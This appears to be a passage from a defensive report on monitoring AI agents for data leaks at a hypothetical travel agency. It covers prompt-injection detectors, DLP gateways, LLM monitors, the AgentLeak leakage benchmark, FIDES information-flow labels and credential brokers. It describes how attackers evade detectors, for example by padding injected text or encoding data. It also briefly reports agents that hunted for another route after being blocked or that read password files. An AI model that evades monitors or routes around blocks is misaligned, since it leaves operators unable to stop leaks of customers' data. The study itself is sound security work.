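| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |

The neural network was the best of the three when all tools were known and the worst when none were. The ranking began to change when about half the tools were new. The network used a single code for "unknown tool", but that code never appeared in its training data, so its response to it was arbitrary. Hiding a fifth of the tool names during training largely fixed this, raising the AUROC with no known tools to 0.794 and keeping false positives at 7% or below.

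Some detectors also relied on clues that an attacker controls, such as the length of the text that tools returned. This text tended to be shorter in attacked runs, probably because of how the benchmark's creators generated those runs. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the injected text, the neural network's recall fell from 68.2% to zero, and the recall of the detector using tool names and behaviour fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They did not check whether the padded attacks would still have fooled an agent.

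None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. One of them, which used the full text, reached an AUROC of 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself. It had largely learned the benchmark's attack phrases, since five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the harmless runs. This is another reason for caution about Zavrak's results for text, which also come from benchmarks.

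AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did transfer. It prompts a language model to check whether the agent's latest action serves the user's request, and needs no training on either benchmark. On AgentDojo, it had an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, although Meta had evaluated the monitor's instructions on the same benchmark. With its own rule for raising an alarm, its precision at a 2% attack rate would still be only 9.6% with Llama. With Claude, it would be 32% on AgentDojo but 5.4% on AgentDrift.

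A monitor like this seems more useful to Larkfield for checking the pattern scanner's matches than for raising alarms by itself. With Claude, it flagged 88.3% of successful attacks and 3.8% of harmless runs on AgentDojo, a likelihood ratio of 23. If its errors are independent of the scanner's, a match that it also flags would have about a 34% chance of being a leak, compared with 2.2% for a scanner match alone. Based on its AgentDrift results, the chance would be only about 6%. It would also miss many accidental leaks, because an agent that pastes a key into a helpful reply is arguably still serving the user's request.

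### Where to put the scanner

The scanner's position determines what it can inspect and whether it can stop a leak. One option is a gateway between the company's software and the language model provider, such as the product documented in Cloudflare's *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)*. This gateway scans the text sent to the model and the text that comes back, including any tool arguments, and can flag or block either. The model returns a tool request before the tool runs, so the gateway can stop a leak written into that request.

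The gateway doesn't decode base64 or follow URLs, so Nadia Brandt's encoded address would get through. It would also miss a file that the agent uploads by running a program, because only the command passes through the gateway, not the file's contents. A second checkpoint between the agent and its tools, as Errico and colleagues propose, could catch some of these leaks. It is also a better place to check the recipient.

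Scanning at the gateway delays replies. Chat software normally shows a reply as the model writes it, but Cloudflare's gateway has to collect the whole reply before scanning it. If a reply takes 20 seconds to write, the customer sees nothing for 20 seconds. A company can avoid the delay by scanning only what goes to the model, but then it won't detect sensitive data in the replies. Scanning and releasing one sentence at a time would shorten the delay, but the scanner could miss a key split between two sentences.

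Cloudflare's policies also apply to everything that passes through a given gateway. Blocking all passport numbers would stop Larkfield's booking agent from working, so Larkfield would need separate gateways for its booking and support agents. After Larkfield adds a rule, the gateway may still serve old replies from its cache (stored answers to repeated requests) without scanning them again.

### Choosing a response

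Larkfield has five main responses to an alarm:

| Response | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Log the match | Doubtful matches that would do little harm | The data still leaves |
| Redact the string | Replies that make sense without it | Breaks tool arguments |
| Hold the message for review | Doubtful matches that could do serious harm | Delay and staff time |
| Block the message | Near-certain leaks | The agent's task fails |
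| Revoke the credential | Credentials that have probably left already | Anything using the credential stops working |

The right response depends on both the probability of a leak and the harm it would do. If p is the probability, holding a message is worthwhile when:

```
p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × cost of holding a harmless message
```

Suppose that holding a harmless message costs Larkfield $10 in staff time and annoyed customers. A leaked payment key would cost $20,000, so Larkfield should hold any message with more than a 0.05% chance of containing one. A message that matches a pattern has a 2.2% chance, well above that threshold. A leaked phone number might cost $100, which raises the threshold to about 9%, so Larkfield should only log a match with the same 2.2% chance. In practice, Larkfield should use a separate probability for each rule, because a match on the SendGrid format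 is far more reliable than a match on any nine digits.

Holding messages works only if somebody reviews them promptly. Reviewing four held messages a day takes 20 minutes at five minutes each. If Larkfield held everything that either the pattern scanner or the entropy check flagged, the reviews would take 17 hours a day, and a customer trying to change tonight's flight might miss it while waiting for a reply.

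Redaction avoids the wait, and a support reply usually still makes sense with "[removed]" in place of a key. But if the scanner removes a passport number from a booking form, the airline will reject the booking or, worse, accept it with the wrong details. It is therefore better to hold or block a tool call than to alter its arguments.

Blocking is appropriate when the evidence is exact, such as a canary in an outgoing message or the payment key being sent to anyone but the payment provider. The agent may still look for another route, as the coding agents did when they couldn't attach their screenshots, so after a serious match Larkfield should pause the agent as well as block the message. Zhang and colleagues' monitor shuts the agent down, but a false alarm could then leave a booking half finished.

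Once a credential has leaked, the only remedy is to revoke it. If the payment provider allows two keys at once, Larkfield can create a new one, switch its systems over and cancel the old one without interrupting payments. If the provider allows only one, a false alarm could stop the company from charging cards until every system has the new key. Larkfield could reasonably replace a low-value key on a single format match. For the payment key, it could ask a person to confirm before cancelling, provided someone can do so within minutes, since the attacker's agent in the Microsoft case needed only five.

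Vendors also scale their responses to the harm. A detection rule in Datadog's *Data exfiltration successful* rates an unblocked leak as critical if it includes personal data or credentials, and as high otherwise. Its recommended steps are to turn on blocking, block the attacker's IP addresses, find out what leaked, and notify users and regulators where necessary. They don't include replacing leaked credentials, which should probably come first. Blocking the attacker's addresses may also achieve little if the hostile instructions came from a web page the agent visited.

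### Logs that store secrets

A scanner that copies each match into its log creates a new store of real secrets, which more people may be able to read than the original. Including the match in an email or chat alert makes further copies. Larkfield can avoid this by recording only the type of credential, the time, the channel, the destination and a hash of the string, keyed with a secret stored elsewhere. Analysts can still compare hashes to tell whether two alerts concern the same credential.

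Reviewers need to see some of the surrounding text to judge a match. Larkfield could show them that text with the string masked and delete the text after a few weeks, but investigators need a complete record that nobody can alter much more than a temporary, masked one. Zhang and colleagues' monitor keeps a record that agents can add to but not delete from. Any password that an agent writes would stay in it, so Larkfield would have to encrypt the record, limit who can read it and replace any credential that ends up there.

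### How companies use these tools

The Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (October 2026), a survey of 433 IT and security professionals, suggests that DLP rarely stops the worst leaks. Among respondents whose organisations had lost data, only 16% said DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* reports the figure as 16% of all detections, which is a different claim. The article also quotes the report's statement that companies mostly use DLP as "a detection and post-event forensics tool".

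The 16% probably understates how often DLP blocks leaks, because a leak that a tool stops in time seldom becomes a company's most significant incident. Jazz, which sponsored and collaborated on the survey, markets its DLP product as a replacement for rule-based tools, so it benefits from findings that make existing products look poor. The survey also covered DLP in general, which mostly monitors employees, so it doesn't measure how well these tools catch leaks by agents.

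In *Most DLP tools catch data loss only after exfiltration* (Mitchell, 2026), 54% of respondents said that most of the alerts they handled were false positives, which agrees with the base-rate arithmetic, and 21% said the workload had led staff to leave. Security teams at 71% of the organisations had met resistance to enforcement in the past two years, and 54% of all respondents had relaxed enforcement in some way, usually for particular teams or uses.

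Companies also don't necessarily block the channels that worry them most. Mitchell reports that 48% of respondents ranked generative AI as the top risk for exfiltration, but only 22% strictly blocked sensitive data from going to it, while 31% strictly blocked such data from going to removable media such as USB sticks, which ranked last at 10%. This may be because few people need a USB stick for work, but blocking an AI tool interrupts tasks that employees do with it every day.

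## Whether a quiet monitor shows that nothing leaked

Suppose Larkfield's staff investigate every alarm for a month and don't find a single leak. The company would like to tell its customers that no data got out. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The monitor inspects every output channel.
2. Leaked data leaves in a form that the detector recognises.
3. The baseline was free of leaks.
4. Any leak is large enough to raise the match rate.

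A chart of the match rate requires all four conditions to be true. A scanner that checks single messages doesn't need a baseline, but it still has to receive the leaked data and recognise it.

### Channels that nobody inspects

*AgentLeak*, a February 2026 benchmark from Polytechnique Montréal, measures the leaks that a check of the final reply misses. It has 1,000 scenarios, split equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario gives the agents a job and typically 29 private facts, about three of which the job requires. A channel counts as leaking if any of the other facts appears in it. Half the scenarios also include an attack.

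The researchers ran the scenarios on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegates to a worker. This gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs. Leakage varied widely across the seven channels:

| Channel | Runs with a leak | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Final reply | 27.2% | 4,979 two-agent runs |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% | 4,979 two-agent runs |
| Shared memory | 46.7% | 4,979 two-agent runs |
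| Tool arguments | 62% to 86%, depending on the model | 100 scenarios per model |
| Logs | Higher than for tool arguments (85% against 74% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 100 scenarios per model |
| Data returned by tools | Not measured at scale | – |
| Saved files | Not measured at scale | – |

With a single agent, the reply contained a leak in 43.2% of runs. With a second agent, that share fell, but the share of runs with a leak in the reply, the agents' messages or their shared memory rose to 68.9%. A company that scanned only replies would have seen fewer leaks after adding the second agent, even though more runs leaked.

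In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, private facts leaked internally but the reply was clean. This is a share of all runs, although the paper describes it as the share of violations that a check of replies would miss. Of the runs that leaked, about six in ten had a clean reply.

The researchers acknowledge that these figures mostly measure oversharing, in which an agent sends more data than the job requires but nobody unauthorised reads it. The figures therefore don't show that outsiders obtained data in most runs. For example, a scheduling agent might send a patient's full medical record to another agent in the same hospital. This becomes exfiltration if the message reaches somebody who isn't entitled to it, for instance through a log that an outside contractor can read.

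The rates also depend on the model, and all five models tested date from 2024. Messages between agents leaked data in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark in *MAS-Guard* with the much newer GPT-5.6-Terra, which leaked data in 23.1% of attack cases. They monitored a different set of channels, so the improvement is hard to measure.

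Larkfield could also scan tool arguments and internal messages. The Montréal researchers tried this in 120 scenarios, using a filter that removed unnecessary private facts from the agents' messages and memory. Internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The filter was given a list of the private facts and which ones each task required, and Larkfield would have to write such a list for every kind of task. In another 50 scenarios, the researchers prohibited agents from sharing any sensitive data, and task completion dropped to between 35% and 65%.

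Scanning more text also causes more false alarms. If Larkfield's agents exchange ten internal messages for every one they send out, the scanner has another 100,000 messages to check each day. At its current false-positive rate, it would raise another 40 false alarms a day.

Some activity would remain hidden from the monitor. Larkfield's booking agent may deal with an airline's agent, and Larkfield can inspect only the messages between the two. Kachuee and colleagues point out that checking messages in this way may miss what the other agent does internally and can't undo it.

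A leak can also happen after the agent has finished writing. In their paper on threat monitoring, Zhang and colleagues describe a cache that indexes stored answers only by the wording of the question. At Larkfield, a customer who asks "When is my flight?" could receive another customer's answer. The agent writes nothing new, so an output scanner has nothing to inspect. Zhang and colleagues suggest planting a canary in one customer's session and looking for it in other customers' replies.

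### A leak with no sensitive string

A text detector can miss data that has been transformed or paraphrased. Leaks are hardest to detect when the sensitive part is the meaning of the text rather than a particular string.

Suppose Larkfield secretly plans to buy a smaller rival, Corran Tours, and close its York office in March. A York hotel asks about next year's bookings, and an agent that has read the plan summarises it in its reply: "We're taking over Corran in the spring, so expect more guests from us but no local office." This message could ruin the purchase, but it contains no credential or personal identifier, its entropy is normal, and it doesn't affect the match rate.

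*AgentLeak* suggests that agents often leak sensitive information in reworded form. Of the leaks its detectors found, 82% were ones that only a language model recognised, such as a statement that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" in place of the diagnostic code. The counts behind this figure add up to only 226, although more than 3,400 runs leaked, so they presumably come from a sample. On 1,000 labelled pieces of text, planted markers and patterns together found 18% of the leaks, and adding a language model raised this to 93.4%.

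The 18% figure is a poor guide to credential leaks, because a paraphrased key is useless to a thief. It is more relevant to medical details and business plans, which Larkfield would need a language model to detect. The combined detector wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless text, which at Larkfield would mean about 480 false alarms a day. The model would also need to be given the contents of the Corran plan before it could recognise a summary of it.

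Other methods could also miss a leaked business plan. A canary phrase in the plan would expose a verbatim copy, but a summary might leave the phrase out. Chauhan and Revankar trained their activation probe to detect leaked credentials, not business plans.

### What a quiet month is worth

The monitor can find a leak only if it inspects the right channel and recognises the data. Larkfield leaks something about once every ten days, or three times in an average month. If the leaks are independent and the monitor finds a share R of them, the chance that a month with no detected leak really had none is:

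```
e^(−3 × (1 − R))
```

The table assumes that 39% of leaks show up in replies, which is roughly the share among the leaking two-agent runs in *AgentLeak*:

| Channels scanned | Share of leaks recognised there | R | Chance that a quiet month had no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 5% |
| Replies only | 18% | 7% | 6% |
| Replies only | 90% | 35% | 14% |
| All | 18% | 18% | 9% |
| All | 90% | 90% | 74% |

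Larkfield would learn almost nothing about leaks of meaning from a pattern scanner on replies. Even when the best monitor in the table raises no alert, there is a 26% chance that something leaked. Larkfield could truthfully tell its customers that it had found no leaks, but not that none had occurred.

The result depends heavily on the leak rate, which a real company wouldn't know. If Larkfield leaked something only once a year, about 92% of months would be free of leaks even without a monitor. A month without alerts would then usually have no leaks, but mostly because leaks were rare rather than because the monitor worked.

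### Labels that follow the data

A company can also control where confidential information goes without recognising it in the text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that gives each piece of data a label, which can list the people who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result. If Alice, Ben and Carol may read the Corran plan, and Ben, Carol and Dev may read the sales figures, only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both.

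The summary keeps this label however the agent words it. Before a tool sends the summary, ordinary program code checks that every recipient is on the list. The York hotel isn't on the list, so the code blocks the message.

This is too strict in its simplest form. Once an agent has read the plan, everything it writes inherits the plan's label, including a routine booking request to the same hotel. FIDES can avoid this by storing the data in a variable and showing the agent only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to a tool, or have a second model, which has no tools, answer a question about its contents. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so the company may decide to let the agent use it more freely.

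Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Prompt injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent but never against FIDES with its policies switched on. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers rejected them after reading the records. The test covered only prompt injections, so it doesn't show how often labels would stop an agent from accidentally leaking data in a summary.

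The protection made the agent less useful. Without attacks, the ordinary agent completed 70% of the travel tasks and 98.8% of the banking tasks, while FIDES completed 41% and 52.5%. Some banking tasks failed because the agent had to follow instructions in an untrusted file, which the policies are meant to prevent. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o handled variables poorly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

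Somebody also has to label the data. Larkfield could label emails automatically by listing the sender and recipients as the permitted readers, as Costa and colleagues suggest. But FIDES treats the user's request as public by default, so a plan that a director pasted into the chat would have no protection unless Larkfield changed that setting.

Labels don't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's decisions. If the agent reads the plan and stops booking rooms in York, a hotel there may guess why, even though no labelled data reached it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also notes that systems of this kind assume that the user, the agent's main model and the tools are trustworthy. An agent pursuing a goal of its own could deliberately reveal information through its choices, so labels offer less assurance against such an agent.

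### A leak that was there from the start

Suppose Larkfield's support agent has put a customer's passport number into a web search about twice a day since its launch. When Larkfield measures its baseline, it counts six matches a day instead of four, which raises the three-sigma limit from 10 to about 13. The passport leak will probably never cause an alarm, and any new leak has to be larger to cause one.

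A monitor could easily classify a leak as normal if the leak comes from an agent's standing instructions. This would have happened with any monitor that learned its baseline while NordLayer's coding assistant was repeatedly reading the password file.

Larkfield can audit the baseline by reading the matches as well as counting them. At six matches a day, thirty days gives 180 matches, which would take 15 hours to review at five minutes each. About 60 of them would be passport numbers in web searches, which a reviewer would notice quickly. Rare leaks would be harder to rule out. Even if the audit found nothing, leaks that cause a match could still occur as often as once every ten days, because at that rate about 5% of 30-day periods would contain none.

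The audit also has to cover leaks the scanner doesn't match. Larkfield can do this by reading a few complete sessions for each kind of task, including the tool arguments and logs. If one kind of task leaks data in half its sessions, five randomly chosen sessions have a 97% chance of including at least one leak. Reading full sessions takes more staff time and exposes private data to the reviewers, and Larkfield would have to repeat it after major updates.

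A sudden fall in the match rate is also worth investigating. If a developer changes the search tool and the rate drops from six to four, the change may have ended an unnoticed leak, in which case the affected customers still need to be told.

Rules that don't use a baseline avoid the problem. Larkfield already has a reason to prohibit passport numbers in web searches, and a rule against them would have caught this leak on the first day.

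### One key can do all the damage

A chart of the match rate can't reveal a single leaked payment key, because one extra match is lost in the normal daily variation.

Counting works better for bulk personal data, where the harm grows with the number of records. By the earlier estimates, a leaked payment key costs Larkfield $20,000 and a leaked phone number $100, so leaking 200 phone numbers does as much harm as leaking one key. If the agent sent those numbers in separate messages on one day, any of the charts would raise an alarm.

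For credentials, Larkfield should therefore act on a single match with a known secret, unless the secret is going to its permitted destination. The scanner has to hold each message until it finishes checking, which causes a short delay. Larkfield also has to add each new key to its list of secrets as soon as somebody creates it.

### Keeping secrets and destinations out of reach

Larkfield can avoid much of this problem by never giving the agent the key, because the agent can't paste a key it doesn't have into a reply. A separate program, called a credential broker, holds the key instead. The agent sends the broker a request to charge the card for a particular booking, and the broker adds the key and sends the request to the payment provider.

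A hijacked agent could still ask the broker to send refunds to an attacker, so the broker needs its own limits, such as a maximum amount and a rule that refunds go only to the original card. Larkfield would have to connect the broker to every service its agents use and protect it well, since it would hold all the keys. The arrangement also fails if the agent can find another copy of a key, as NordLayer's assistant did in a configuration file.

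The variables that Costa and colleagues use could do something similar for personal data. A booking agent could fill in an airline's form by writing the name of the variable that holds a passport number, without seeing the number. But hiding data can make an agent less capable. When agents could pass variables to tools but not look inside them, they completed 43% of the travel tasks, compared with 70% for the ordinary agent. That test hid untrusted data, not confidential data, so hiding passport numbers could affect performance quite differently.

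Larkfield can also limit which servers its agents can connect to. If the booking agent can reach only the payment provider and approved airlines and hotels, it can't send data directly to an attacker's server, whatever form the data takes. This is one of the few defences that could stop a leak of paraphrased data without anyone having labelled the data. But a travel agency constantly deals with unfamiliar hotels, and each new one would have to wait for approval.

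Data can also leak through an approved destination. GitHub was a legitimate service for the coding agents that published internal screenshots there, and a support agent must be able to email customers, one of whom may be an attacker. The York hotel would probably be on the approved list too.

### Whether content inspection is worth having

Costa and colleagues argue that content inspection is too weak to rely on, because filters and model training work only some of the time and so "do not give strong assurance" against prompt injection. They want critical uses such as banking and medicine to have rules that code enforces every time. They consider asking people to approve doubtful actions a poor substitute, because people get tired of the requests and attackers can trick them.

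Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of 142 studies on AI-assisted software development. They find that most defences depend on a model's judgement and address isolated threats, while the risks grow with an agent's permissions. They call for enforceable limits on agents' authority. Their criticism applies more to language models used as detectors than to format rules, which give the same answer every time but can't recognise sensitive data that has been summarised.

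Others see inspection as a useful layer of defence. Zhang and colleagues argue that no application built on a language model will be completely free of failures or security breaches, so companies should expect and monitor for them. They treat DLP results as one signal among several. A company would also compare each reply before and after redaction, measure the share of sensitive fields it had masked in its logs, and record which documents the agent retrieved and for whom. In the Corran case, that record could show that the agent had opened the plan shortly before writing to the hotel, which would give an investigator somewhere to start.

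Kachuee and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. In their rerun of the AgentLeak attacks, they switched parts of their system on and off:

| Protection | Attack cases with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 23.1% |
| Fixed checks of routes, message formats and agents' capabilities | 22.8% |
| A language model checks whether the content is allowed | 5.7% |
| Full system | 5.0% |
| FIDES | 0.0% |

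The fixed checks made almost no difference, probably because the agents were overusing routes they had permission to use. Checking the content helped much more. The researchers were testing their own system, and an AI model wrote its rules after seeing sample cases from the same benchmark, so the system may do worse elsewhere. FIDES stopped every leak in this test, but across all six benchmarks it completed too few harmless tasks to meet the researchers' standard. The researchers say their system doesn't replace access control or network security.

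A 5% failure rate is a bigger problem against attacks than against accidents. Accidental leaks don't adapt to the scanner, so catching 95% of them prevents most of the harm. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%. Inspection is therefore a reasonable main defence against accidental leaks of phone numbers, but Larkfield's payment key also needs a broker and strict limits on where it can go.
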